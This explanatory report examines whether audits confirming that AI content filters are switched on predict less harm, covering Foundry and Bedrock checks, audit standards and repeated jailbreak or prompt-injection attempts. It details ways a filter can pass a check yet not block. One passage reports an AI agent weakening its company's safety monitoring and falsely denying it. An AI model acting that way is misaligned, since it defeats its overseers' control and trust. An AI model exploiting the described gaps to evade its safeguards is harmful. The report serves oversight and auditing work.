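# Does checking that AI safeguards are switched on predict less harm?

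## What it means for a safeguard to be present, to work and to reduce harm

Companies that build or run AI systems use safeguards, which are measures meant to stop a system from causing harm or helping a person cause it. Outsiders who want reassurance about those safeguards often look to an audit. Many audits include a pass-or-fail configuration check, in which the auditor checks whether a safeguard is present, switched on and set the way a policy requires. A pass shows only that the settings are correct, and it takes different evidence to show whether fewer people are harmed at companies that pass.

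A hypothetical company runs a health chatbot that answers questions about symptoms, side effects and doses. The company rents its language model from a large developer and has added a content filter, a smaller program that reads each user message and draft answer. The filter is meant to block dangerous ones, such as a reply that tells a suicidal person how much of a painkiller is fatal. An auditor sees on the administration page that the filter is enabled for self-harm and drug misuse, confirms that its sensitivity matches the company's written policy, saves a screenshot and records a pass.

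The auditor now knows that the company has the filter, that somebody turned it on, and that its setting matched the policy at that time. This rules out some real failures, such as a filter that exists only in sales material or one that an engineer switched off during a repair and forgot about. But the auditor does not know whether the filter recognises a question about overdoses when the user words it as worry about a relative, or whether blocked users simply rephrase and try again. The screenshot also does not show what happens after the filter recognises something. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes an open filter for user prompts in which the classifier supplies a score and the application around it decides whether to block the prompt, ask the user to clarify, pass it to a human reviewer or just log it. Two companies can therefore both have such a filter enabled while one blocks dangerous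 messages and the other only records them in a log that nobody reads.

Developers use several kinds of safeguard. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they add content filters that run outside the model. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks the model's response before it is sent. If a model can take actions such as running code or sending email, developers limit its tools. They withhold some, require human approval for others, or confine the model to a sandbox, a closed environment from which it cannot directly affect anything outside. Companies also monitor accounts for signs of misuse and block the people responsible. Guardrails are safeguards that screen inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs, which includes content filters but not refusal training. Some bodies define "safeguard" more narrowly. The UK AI Security Institute's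 *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers only technical measures developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions from a model.

A configuration check reveals more about some safeguards than others. It can show whether a filter is switched on. Refusal training has no switch, so an auditor can at most tell from the settings which version of the model the company is running. Account enforcement depends partly on staff. A setting can confirm that the system flags suspicious users, but staff still have to review the flags.

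### Three questions

Much of the confusion about safeguards comes from treating three questions as one: whether the safeguard is present, whether it stops what it should, and whether there is less harm. People in computer security have dealt with these questions for longer than people in AI. They and auditors use the word "control" for any safeguard that an organisation can require and check. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a guide to measuring controls, Special Publication 800-55. The current edition, *Measurement Guide for Information Security* (Schroeder, Trinh and Pillitteri, 2024), replaced one from 2008 and sorts measures into four types: implementation, effectiveness, efficiency and impact. Efficiency concerns speed, such as how quickly a company notices and repairs a broken control, and is not discussed further here. The other three types correspond,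 in order, to the three questions, though impact is a poor match for the question about harm.

| Question | For the health chatbot | Closest type in Schroeder and colleagues | What that type covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the safeguard there? | The filter is on and matches the policy | Implementation | Progress in putting controls in place, such as the percentage of systems whose password policies match requirements |
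| Does it stop what it should? | The filter stops dangerous exchanges and lets harmless ones through | Effectiveness | How well controls are working and whether they achieve the desired results |
| Is there less harm? | Fewer people are injured after using the chatbot | Impact, in part | Effects on the organisation: costs, fines, penalties, business value, public trust |

NIST uses "impact" to mean the effect on the organisation that owns the controls. That makes sense for a security department, whose employer is usually a victim when an attacker gets in. It fits the chatbot less well, because the person at risk is a user or a stranger. If someone takes a fatal dose after reading an answer, the company's impact measures cover any resulting lawsuit, fine or loss of trust, but not the death itself. If nobody connects the death to the chatbot, they show nothing. "Outcome" is a safer word for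 harm that happens in the world, as opposed to a setting, a test score or a financial loss to the company.

The guide does include incidents, but under effectiveness. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of a chart showing how the percentage of security incidents caused by badly configured access controls changes over five years. This is closer to an outcome than any test score is, but the percentage can fall while harm rises. If incidents from access controls hold steady and all other incidents double, the chart will show an improvement. Measuring harm requires counting both the harm itself and the people or systems exposed to it.

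Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) divide AI audits in a similar way in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*. Compliance audits check whether a system adheres to laws and policies, safety and security audits test whether it withstands misuse and attack, and large-scale impact audits look for unintended harm across populations. They point out that impact audits often have to follow a system over time and draw on several disciplines. A configuration check is normally part of a compliance audit and can take only minutes.

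A safeguard can be present without working, or work without reducing harm. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, rated twenty mechanisms for monitoring AI systems in use, verifying claims about them and enforcing rules on them, and judged that the underlying technology for fifteen is already in commercial production. That rating covers only availability, and by Ansari's analysis it holds only when the company deploying the system cooperates and the user has low or medium capability. So a company can buy a real guardrail and switch it on with no assurance that it will stop a skilled attacker.

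A guardrail can also work on every case in a test and still change very little. Suppose the chatbot's filter catches a blunt request for a lethal dose. If the model behind the filter would have refused that request anyway, the catch prevented nothing, because a filter adds protection only when it stops something that nothing else would have stopped. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested seven monitors on harmful requests and found that each caught the requests the model refused more often than the ones the model answered. Filters are ordinarily scored by the share of harmful requests they flag, which gives full credit for catching either kind. Karne did not measure harm to anyone, and real users' requests may differ from a benchmark's, but the reason for not counting redundant catches as added protection does not depend on the numbers.

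The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment with guidance from over 100 experts, rates content filters a very effective way to reduce accidental harm and misuse, though it warns that some attacks defeat them. The same chapter lists limited evidence on how well safeguards perform across the varied real-world uses of AI as a key challenge for policymakers. These statements can both be true if the rating rests mainly on tests, but "very effective" should not be taken as a measured fall in injuries.

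### What it means for a check to predict harm

A configuration check predicts harm if someone who knows its result can forecast harm better than someone who doesn't. The check need not predict harm with certainty or explain why it happens. Security people would call such a check a leading indicator, because it measures something that comes before incidents. Leading indicators are attractive because lagging indicators, such as injury counts, change only after people have been hurt.

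To see how such a forecast would work, suppose an auditor checks the chatbot filters of 1,000 companies in January, and 500 pass and 500 fail. By the end of December, 30 of the companies that passed and 60 of those that failed have had a serious incident. Without the check results, the forecast risk for any one company would be 90 in 1,000, or 9%. With them, it is 6% for a company that passed and 12% for one that failed.

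The usual summary of such a comparison is the relative risk, also called the risk ratio, which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in the other.

Relative risk = (30 / 500) / (60 / 500) = 6% / 12% = 0.5

A value of 1 would mean that companies that passed and companies that failed ran the same risk, so the check would not help forecast harm. Here the companies that passed ran half the risk of those that failed. Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic for diseases. *Measures of Risk*, from a course text by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, works through a chickenpox outbreak among Oregon schoolchildren in 2002, in which 18 of 152 vaccinated children and 3 of 7 unvaccinated children fell ill. The risks are 11.8% and 42.9%, and the relative risk is 0.28. Most of the sick children, 18 of 21, had been vaccinated, because nearly all the children had. Similarly, a list of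 incidents at companies with filters is not evidence that filters fail unless one also knows how many companies have them. The outbreak also had only seven unvaccinated children for comparison, and if almost every company has a safeguard, there will likewise be few companies without it to compare them with.

That second difficulty also affects forecasters, who learn less from a pass as a safeguard becomes more routine. If the risks stay at 6% for companies that pass and 12% for those that fail, but 950 of the 1,000 companies pass, there will be 57 incidents among those 950 and 6 among the other 50, an overall risk of 6.3%. The relative risk is still 0.5, but learning that a company passed lowers the forecast only from 6.3% to 6%. A fail is still informative, because it raises the forecast to 12%.

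The relative risk of 0.5 doesn't show that the filter reduced harm. The Northwest Center for Public Health Practice's *Measuring Risk in Epidemiology* warns that some unknown factor may be driving both the exposure and the outcome. In the example with 500 companies in each group, the filter might do nothing, and the risk might depend instead on whether a company employs people who work on safety. Say the risk is 4% with such staff and 14% without. If companies with safety staff also tend to keep their filters on, 400 of the 500 that pass might have such staff, against 100 of the 500 that fail. The companies that pass would then have 30 incidents, 16 among the 400 with safety staff and 14 among the other 100. The companies that fail would have 60, 4 among the 100 with safety staff and 56 among the other 400. The incident counts and the relative risk would be the same as before, even though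 the filter prevented nothing.

Simply comparing companies with and without a safeguard can also make an effective safeguard look harmful. A health company whose users ask its chatbot about overdoses has more reason to install a filter than a company whose chatbot suggests recipes. If the filter halves the health company's risk of harm from 20% to 10%, and the recipe company has a 2% risk without a filter, the company with the filter still has five times the risk of the company without one.

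Whether a check only needs to predict harm, or must also show that the safeguard reduces it, depends on who is using the check. An insurer setting a price can use a check that only identifies careful companies, as long as it continues to do so. The owner of the health chatbot, deciding whether to pay for a filter, and a regulator considering making filters compulsory both need to know what the filter itself would change. If the companies in the example passed because they had safety staff, forcing the other 500 to turn on a filter would produce 500 more passes without reducing incidents. The check would also stop working as a predictor, because careful and careless companies would all pass.

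### The case for configuration checks

Auditors should still check settings, mostly for practical reasons, rather than go straight to testing safeguards or measuring harm. The second volume of NIST's *Measurement Guide*, on running a measurement programme, recommends measures that are easy to obtain, feasible and repeatable. Reading a setting does well on all three, since an auditor with the right access can do it in minutes and a script can do it every night. Schroeder and colleagues note that evaluating measures of implementation may be as simple as comparing the percentage of controls in place with the target.

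A configuration check establishes less than a test of the filter, but its result is usually correct. It is also hard to dispute, because two auditors who look at the same switch will record the same thing. Two people testing the filter must first agree on which questions are dangerous, and they may not. A parent needs to know the maximum safe dose of a painkiller, but a suicidal person might ask the same question. A bad test can be worse than none. Schroeder and colleagues give the example of phishing tests, in which an employer sends its staff simulated fraudulent emails; a poorly designed test may show a better success rate but provide less information about whether staff would spot a convincing fake.

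AI products also change quickly. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as companies alter models and the software around them. They want automated monitoring of, among other things, configuration drift, the gradual departure of settings from what was approved. Nobody can rerun a large adversarial test every time an engineer edits a file, but rereading the file is practical. Although Brundage and colleagues warn repeatedly that auditing could decay into box-ticking, they still begin from the need to verify that promised safeguards exist and to detect when they do not.

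The last reason is almost a matter of logic. A filter can only help if it is on, so a failed check shows that it is contributing nothing, while a pass doesn't show how much it contributes. A fail does not prove that users are coming to harm, since the model may refuse dangerous requests by itself. But it is easy to detect and often easy to fix. If the auditor had found the health chatbot's filter switched off, the company could have turned it on that afternoon. Schroeder and colleagues advise organisations never to drop such checks entirely, even after they shift attention and money to measuring effectiveness and impact.

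## How a configuration check works and what audit standards ask for

A configuration check begins with a list of deployments, which are copies of a model that a company has set up for its applications to call. One company may have dozens. For each deployment, an auditor or a script compares the safeguard settings with a required baseline and records a pass or a fail. The final report usually gives the share of deployments that passed.

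Suppose the company with the health chatbot now runs four deployments, and its policy requires a self-harm filter that blocks anything of medium severity or worse. The check might find this:

| Deployment | Self-harm filter | When the filter detects something | Lowest severity it flags | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient chatbot | On | Blocks it | Medium | Pass |
| Staff assistant | On | Only logs it | Medium | Fail |
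| Appointment bot | On | Blocks it | High | Fail |
| Old symptom checker | Off | – | – | Exempt |

Only one deployment in four meets the policy, which is 25%. But the company has exempted the old symptom checker because it can't run the filter, and the reported share depends on how the company counts that exemption. If it leaves the exempt deployment out, one in three passes, or 33%. Azure Policy, Microsoft's service for checking cloud resources against rules, is more generous. The formula in Microsoft's *Azure Policy compliance states* is:

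Compliance percentage = (compliant + exempt + unknown + protected) / total resources

If one of a company's four deployments is compliant and another is exempt, the company scores 50%. Counting the exempt deployment as a pass, even though it has no filter, doubles the score from 25%.

Rules that a person has to confirm by hand usually start as "Unknown", so a rule that nobody has confirmed yet also counts towards compliance. A single deployment's overall status can mislead too, because Azure shows a deployment as compliant if it meets nine policies and is exempt from a tenth, even if the tenth is about self-harm. Anyone who receives only a percentage should ask how many exemptions it includes and why the company granted them.

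The list of deployments deserves at least as much scrutiny as the percentage, because a deployment that isn't on the list can't fail the check. Brundage and colleagues call one version of this problem "portfolio blindness". AI developers run many systems, including previews for partners, versions adapted for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An auditor can correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but miss a riskier system.

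### Checks for Microsoft Foundry and Amazon Bedrock

Microsoft Foundry is a service for building and running AI applications. A Foundry guardrail is a set of controls, each of which specifies a risk to detect, where to scan for it, and what to do if the scan finds it. To check guardrails across a company, an administrator writes a policy listing the controls that every deployment must have. Microsoft calls these the "minimum settings required" for a deployment to count as compliant.

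The administrator then chooses which part of the company's cloud account the policy covers and adds any exceptions. Microsoft suggests exceptions for test environments and for "legacy deployments that can't meet new requirements", which would include the old symptom checker. Azure Policy scans the deployments, and Foundry marks the ones that fall short with "Violations detected". The administrator can open a failed deployment, compare its settings with the requirement, and press "Fix now" to change them. The status updates within a few minutes. This makes the check useful for repairs, but an auditor who sees only the current status can't tell how long a deployment fell short before it was fixed.

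The check also reports problems without preventing them. Microsoft lists four ready-made Azure policies for content filtering, all in preview. Their descriptions begin with "Mandate", but administrators can set them only to "Audit" or "Disabled". The policy that restricts which models a company may deploy also offers "Deny", which blocks any deployment that breaks the rule. If a company relies on the ready-made filtering policies, an engineer can still launch a chatbot with a weak filter, and the company will find out at the next scan.

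Customers of Amazon Bedrock, which rents out models from Amazon and other developers, instead create a guardrail as a separate object and then have to attach it to something. Prowler, a security scanner independent of Amazon, has a check called *Bedrock has at least one guardrail configured in the audited region*, which passes if one guardrail exists in each region scanned. According to the documentation, the check "does not verify that guardrails are attached to agents" or used in individual calls to a model. Prowler's suggested command for fixing a failure creates a guardrail with a single filter, for hate speech. A health company that ran this command and did nothing more would pass with a guardrail that had no filter for dangerous medical advice and that none of its applications used. Prowler does advise customers to attach the guardrail afterwards, and it has a separate check for agents,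 which are AI systems that can take actions as well as answer questions.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which runs Bedrock, has published a way to check whether applications actually use guardrails. AWS architect Chakraborty notes in *Implementing a serverless architecture to detect absence of Guardrails in Amazon Bedrock* that guardrails are "optional by default" when an application calls a model. Chakraborty describes a program that checks the log of each successful call for signs in the response that a guardrail ran. If it finds none, it records the call and emails the security team, at most once a day for each user or role. This is much better evidence than the existence of a guardrail, because it concerns what happened to real messages. But the check works only if the customer has turned on logging, and it alerts the team only after the model has answered.

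Customers can now avoid some of this checking. In April 2026, AWS announced in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails supports cross-account safeguards with centralized control and management* that a security team can apply one guardrail to all Bedrock calls across an organisation, and that the people running individual accounts can't modify it. AWS says the team no longer needs to verify each account's configuration separately. This improves on relying on every engineer to remember the guardrail, but some settings still need checking, because the team can exclude particular models or choose a "Selective" mode, which relies on each application to tag the content that needs screening.

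### What a pass can hide

Both cloud services let a filter run without blocking anything. In Foundry, the "Annotate" action labels harmful content and lets it through, while "Annotate and block" stops it. Bedrock has a similar option, which AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* defines as "Take no action but return what the guardrail detects". A company can use this mode to test a new filter on real traffic and see how many harmless messages it would have blocked, before customers are affected. But if nobody remembers to switch the filter to blocking, a check that only tests whether the filter is on will still pass. Microsoft has a separate ready-made policy for the filtering mode, so a company can catch the mistake if it has applied that policy.

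A filter that blocks can still be set too loosely. Foundry's filters grade content as safe, low, medium or high in severity, and the setting is the lowest grade that the filter flags, so Low is the strictest setting and High the loosest. According to Microsoft, the default is Medium, which lets low-severity content through. That may suit a general assistant but be too loose for a health chatbot, whose users might ask about overdoses indirectly.

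The setting names can also confuse an auditor. Microsoft describes Foundry's High setting as one that "Flags only the most severe content" and in the same table calls it "Most restrictive". Judging by what it flags, it is the loosest setting apart from off. On Bedrock, HIGH is the strictest strength, because the filter blocks even content it classifies as harmful with low confidence. An auditor who wrote "filters must be set to High" for Bedrock and reused the rule for Foundry would approve the weakest active filter.

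An application can also override a Foundry deployment's guardrail for a single call by naming a different one in the request header, according to Microsoft. The deployment's settings don't change, so a script that reads them every night would still find the right guardrail and would not detect the override.

Agents create another gap of this kind. In Foundry, an agent's guardrail completely replaces the guardrail of the model it uses. In Microsoft's example, the model and the agent each have violence filters on inputs and outputs, but the agent has none on its tools. The service would then scan the user's request and the agent's final answer, but not the instructions the agent sends to its tools or what the tools return. Some newer controls don't work for agents. If a customer adds one to an agent's guardrail, it appears in the list but has no effect.

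Configuration drift can also make a pass out of date. Brundage and colleagues give examples of small changes that can cause this, such as an engineer connecting a new tool, relaxing a threshold, or sending some users' messages to a different model at certain times of day. They also warn about auditors who examine a staging system, the copy engineers use for testing, without confirming that the live system has the same settings. Automated checks can catch some of these problems. Microsoft says Azure Policy evaluates a deployment again when somebody updates it, so it should detect a relaxed threshold. It would not detect that a new version of the filter's classifier recognised less than the old one if the settings stayed the same.

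Finally, the reported status may be false, sometimes because of an ordinary software fault. Trend Micro's *Ensure Guardrails Are Associated with All Active Bedrock Agents* describes how to check that the guardrail listed for an agent still exists, because somebody may have deleted it. An AI agent may also cause a false report. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so. An auditor can guard against false reports by taking the status from records that the audited system can't alter, or by sending a message that the filter should block and checking whether it does.

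Better configuration checks would catch most of these problems. A script can run every night, reading the action and the threshold as well as the on switch, and looking at logs of individual calls. But the settings don't show how well the filter recognises harmful content. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards* (2026) says that guardrails help block "up to 88%" of harmful content in text and images. A particular customer's rate could be well below that maximum, depending on which filters it uses, how strict they are and what its users send. A configuration check covers only the filters and their strictness.

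### How auditors grade evidence

Auditors have long distinguished between reading about a control and trying it. NIST's Special Publication 800-53A (2022), a guide to assessing security and privacy controls, sets out three methods. Auditors can examine documents, settings and records, interview the people who run the control, or test the control by making it operate under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do.

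For the health chatbot, an auditor could examine the filter's settings and the record of changes to them. The auditor could also interview the engineers, and might learn that three people can turn the filter off and that nobody reads its alerts at weekends. To test the filter, the auditor would send the chatbot questions about overdoses. An automated script that reads the settings every night counts as examination rather than testing, because it never gives the filter anything to stop.

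A reader can't learn much from the word "tested" in an audit report, because NIST's guide has auditors choose how deeply and how widely to apply each method, from basic through focused to comprehensive. One auditor might type a single blunt question into the patient chatbot, while another might try hundreds of wordings in several languages on all four deployments, and both could truthfully report that they had tested the filter. NIST also tells auditors to determine whether controls are producing the "desired outcome", meaning that they meet the organisation's security and privacy requirements. Auditors can determine this without counting any injuries.

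SOC 2, the best-known audit report in the software business, comes in two types that cover different lengths of time. An accountancy firm writes the report under standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, and customers often ask to see it before they buy a cloud service. In a Type 1 report, the auditor gives an opinion on whether the company's controls are suitably designed and in place on one date. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls operated effectively over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

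Type 2 is much more informative about drift. Suppose the chatbot's filter was off for 5 days out of 180. An auditor who checked one random day would have a 3% chance of finding this. An auditor who checked the records for 25 random days would have a 53% chance, and a script that read the setting every day would catch all five days. These figures assume that the records are accurate and that nobody fixed the settings before the auditor's visit, which would be easier to do for a single known date.

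In a SOC 2 Type 2 report, "operated effectively" means only that the control worked as the company described it. If the description is "the content filter is enabled on all production deployments", a clean report shows that the filter stayed on for the whole period. To learn whether the filter stops dangerous answers, a customer would need a description such as "staff test the filter every month on a specified set of harmful requests, and it blocks at least 95% of them". The auditor could then check that staff ran the tests and that the filter reached 95%. SOC 2 allows such controls but does not require them.

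### What current rules require

Rules for AI safeguards can require evidence that a safeguard is present, that the company follows a process for managing it, or that it has an effect. Four sets of rules are fairly representative of current practice.

*AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (June 2026), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, contains the most detailed instructions for auditors. AICM is the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, and an application provider is a company like the one with the health chatbot. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and companies can pay an accredited body to certify that they meet it.

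The other two apply to developers of the most powerful models. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a state law passed in 2025. Both require developers to have a safety framework, a document that sets out how they assess and limit the most serious risks from their models.

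| Rule | Presence | Process | Demonstrated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance guidelines | "Verify that technical output validation measures are in place" | "Confirm that AI-specific Red Teaming exercises are conducted regularly" | "Verify the effectiveness of the input validation monitoring control" |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Select and document the necessary controls | "Establish", "implement" and "maintain" a management system | Evaluate the effectiveness of the management system |
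| EU code of practice | "Implement" appropriate safety mitigations | Supply a safety framework to the EU's AI Office | Mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure" |
| California's SB 53 | No particular safeguard | "Write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework | Describe the approach to using third parties to assess "the effectiveness of mitigations" |

Audit standards mostly cover management processes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as a standard that "audits whether management processes exist", and notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover model development as well as products. Such a certificate is evidence that somebody at the company is responsible for AI risks and reviews them on a schedule. But two certified companies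 could have filters of very different quality, because the standard sets no minimum performance for filters.

The Cloud Security Alliance asks auditors to check more than whether a filter is switched on. Besides the steps in the table, it tells them to confirm that red teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system, covers attacks in several languages and other specialised techniques. Auditors must also ensure that the company improves its filters in response to the findings. A company that only switched on a filter should fail this audit. But the guidelines for input and output filters set no pass mark. If red teamers got past the filter in 40% of attempts, and the company documented the result and made some improvement, an auditor could reasonably record that it had followed every step.

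An auditor would also learn little about a safeguard's effect from some of the measurements the guidelines suggest. One is the "prompt rejection rate", the share of user messages that the application rejects. If the health chatbot rejects 2% of messages, the filter might be catching nearly all the dangerous ones, or it might be missing most of them and blocking worried parents. The rate can rise because the filter has improved, because more people are attempting something harmful, or because someone has made the filter too strict.

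The EU code comes closest to requiring developers to show that a mitigation works, because they can't show that it is robust under adversarial pressure without having someone attack it. But the code leaves what counts as "sufficiently" robust to judgement, so the result depends on who attacks the mitigation and how much failure they accept. SB 53 is weaker. It requires developers to describe their approach to using third parties to assess their mitigations, but doesn't require them to hire any.

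SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation. The value of this depends on how precise the frameworks are. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many of the commitments used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate". An auditor can fail a company whose policy requires a filter at medium severity if the filter is set to High, but it is hard to see how anyone could fail a company that promised to consider filters as appropriate. The paper also notes that what counts as a violation under SB 53 remains legally unclear.

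Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks, so a company with a vague framework may still have excellent safeguards, and companies may have tightened their frameworks since. One of their criteria would make frameworks much easier to audit. They want each company to set a measurable danger threshold and a measurable standard for its safeguards, and to pause if a model crosses the threshold and its safeguards don't meet the standard. For example, a framework might specify that once a model can give real help with a biological weapon, its safeguards must withstand a fixed number of hours of expert attack. An auditor could check this by running or observing the test.

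The EU code and SB 53 also require developers to report serious safety incidents to public authorities. Unlike the audit steps above, these reports measure actual harm, but only in serious cases. To relate the incidents to safeguards, a researcher would also need to know which safeguards were running at the time and how many similar systems had no incident.

The health chatbot company would probably be outside both the EU code and SB 53, since it rents its model. It might hold an ISO certificate or a SOC 2 report, or hire an auditor who uses the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, generally because customers want it to. The rules with legal force therefore apply mainly to the companies that make the models. The chatbot company decides whether its filter is set to block or only to log, and it is subject mostly to voluntary standards.

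### Proposed levels of assurance

Audits vary so much in depth that Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each audit of a leading AI developer with one of four AI Assurance Levels, which show how much confidence the audit supports. The level describes the strength of the evidence rather than the safety of the company, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

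An audit at the lowest level, AAL-1, typically takes a few weeks and focuses on one system. The auditors send their own test questions to several versions of the model, do limited red teaming, and read some internal documents. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-1 achievable now and recommend it as the starting point for all developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems. The few developers with the most advanced models, they argue, should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. An AAL-2 audit takes months, during which auditors interview staff in several departments, repeat some of the company's own tests to check the results, and confirm that the model they examined is the one the public uses.

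AAL-1 and AAL-2 audits can detect mistakes but are less likely to detect fraud. At AAL-3, auditors would work with the company for several years, with full access to its models and authority to investigate anything that worried them. At AAL-4, they would continuously verify the company's systems, computing hardware and governance to rule out serious deception. When the proposal appeared in January 2026, Brundage and colleagues did not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 was feasible yet.

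A configuration check would not qualify even for AAL-1, which requires auditors to try to make the system misbehave. Auditors at that level can also turn the safety classifiers on and off, so they can send the same harmful requests under both settings and find out which ones only the classifiers stopped.

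## The steps between an enabled setting and a harm prevented

Suppose a suicidal user asks the health chatbot how much of a painkiller is fatal. The enabled filter prevents harm only if the exchange passes through it, it recognises the danger, and the application blocks the answer instead of just logging it. The user must then not get the answer by rewording the question, and must not come to the same harm by some other route. Each of these steps can be given a number:

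- Coverage is the share of harmful attempts that pass through the safeguard at all.
- The detection rate is the share of those attempts that the safeguard recognises.
- The enforcement rate is the share of recognised attempts that the application blocks.
- The hold rate is the share of blocked attempts that the same person does not later complete on the same system.
- Displacement is the share of the remaining harm that happens anyway by another route.

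Multiplying them gives a rough estimate of what the safeguard achieves:

Share of harm prevented = coverage × detection rate × enforcement rate × hold rate × (1 − displacement)

This formula is a simplification made for this report and does not appear in any standard. An attempt is one person's pursuit of one harmful goal, however many messages it takes. The detection rate applies to the first message, and the hold rate applies to everything the person tries on that system afterwards. The formula counts only attempts that would have ended in harm without the filter, so it excludes requests that the model would have refused anyway. It also treats all harms as equally serious and leaves out false positives, such as a blocked question from a worried parent.

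Each factor is conditional on the one before, so averages from different groups of people can't simply be multiplied together. Suppose half of all attempts come from casual users and half from determined ones. A filter blocks 90% of the casual attempts and 30% of the determined ones, and 90% of blocked casual users give up, but only 20% of blocked determined users do. The filter therefore stops 43.5% of attempts for good. Multiplying the average share blocked (60%) by the average share who give up (55%) gives only 33%. The share of blocked users who give up is actually 72.5%, because three-quarters of them are casual users.

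The factors also vary by type of harm. The system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026), the AI developer Anthropic's report on its tests of the model, compares the bare model with the same model in Anthropic's app, where a system prompt gives it standing instructions. With the system prompt, the share of simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm that the model handled appropriately throughout rose from 60% to 94%. For conversations about elections, the share was 90% without the prompt and 88% with it, a difference within the margin of error. A health company that uses the bare model would have to write its own instructions.

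### Two chatbots that pass the same check

Chatbots A and B each have a content filter, and an auditor has confirmed that both are on. The figures below are invented.

| Out of 10,000 harmful attempts | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Pass through the filter | 9,500 (coverage 0.95) | 6,000 (coverage 0.60) |
| The filter recognises | 8,550 (detection 0.90) | 4,200 (detection 0.70) |
| The application blocks | 8,550 (enforcement 1.0) | 2,100 (enforcement 0.50) |
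| The user does not complete later on the same chatbot | 6,840 (hold 0.80) | 1,050 (hold 0.50) |
| Harm prevented, after displacement of 0.10 | 6,156, or about 62% | 945, or about 9% |

A's filter prevents more than six times as much harm as B's, although none of B's figures is unusual. B might have put the filter on nine of its ten deployments and exempted an old one that attracts 40% of the harmful attempts. It might block messages about self-harm but only log those about drug misuse. B's filter recognises 70% of the harmful attempts that reach it, and the loss at this step compounds with the losses at the others.

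Multiplication also affects which step is most worth fixing. Buying a perfect classifier would raise the share of harm prevented at B's company from 9% to 13.5%. Switching the remaining filters from logging to blocking, with the current classifier, would raise it to 19% and cost much less.

How much of this an auditor can learn from settings depends on the factor:

| Factor | What a configuration check can show | What else is needed |
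|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Which deployments have the filter | Logs of where harmful attempts arrive |
| Detection rate | The filter's strictness and sometimes its version | A test with harmful and harmless cases |
| Enforcement rate | Whether the filter blocks or only logs | Records of what staff did, if they review the flags |
| Hold rate | Whether account bans are on | A test in which people keep trying, or records that follow blocked users |
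| Displacement | Nothing | Outcome data from outside the company |

A thorough configuration check could find B's exempt deployment and its logging-only filters. If the company fixed both, so that B matched A on coverage and enforcement, B would prevent about 30% of harm. That is well above 9%, but still less than half of what A prevents. The auditor would see no remaining difference between A's and B's settings.

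### Repeated tries

A filter that stops 99% of attempts seems close to complete protection. But suppose a user can try 100 times and the tries are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The chance that at least one gets through is:

1 − 0.99^100 = 63%

The hold rate in the main formula reflects this. The filter stops 99% of users on their first try, but only 37% of those users are still blocked after 99 more tries.

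*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives a similar example. If a jailbreak (a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards) has a 1% chance of working on each try, the chance that it works at least once in 90 tries is about 60%. The paper warns that this calculation may not apply to attackers who adapt, or to requests that differ in difficulty.

Repeating a request helps a user less when some requests are harder to get past a filter than others. Suppose a filter always misses one particular request in every 100 and always catches the other 99. Its detection rate is 99%, but a user who picks a request at random and repeats it 100 times has only a 1% chance of success, because repetition doesn't help with the other 99. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026), a paper on security testing, makes the general point that using the average success rate overstates the effect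 of repetition when some cases are harder than others.

Most filters probably fall between these extremes. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on repeated sampling from AI models, gives formulas for the case where each request has its own success rate and the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with shape parameters α and β. The average success rate is α / (α + β), and the correlation between two tries at the same request is 1 / (α + β + 1). The chance that n tries all fail is B(α, β + n) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. With α = 0.1 and β = 9.9, the average is 1% and the correlation is only 0.09, but the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 22%, compared with 63% if the tries were independent.

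Tests of real models show the same pattern. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent will read, such as a web page or an email. An automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios, and 0.56% of the tries succeeded. If the tries had been independent and equally difficult, at least one would have succeeded in about 27 scenarios, but this happened in only 13. When the model was operating a computer screen, 0.54% of tries succeeded, all in one scenario out of 14. Under the same assumptions, there would have been successes in about nine.

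An attack is more likely to succeed at least once if it is tried repeatedly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which covers an older model, reports that a strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the tries were independent, the rate would be 38% within ten, close to the reported figure, and 99% within 100, well above it.

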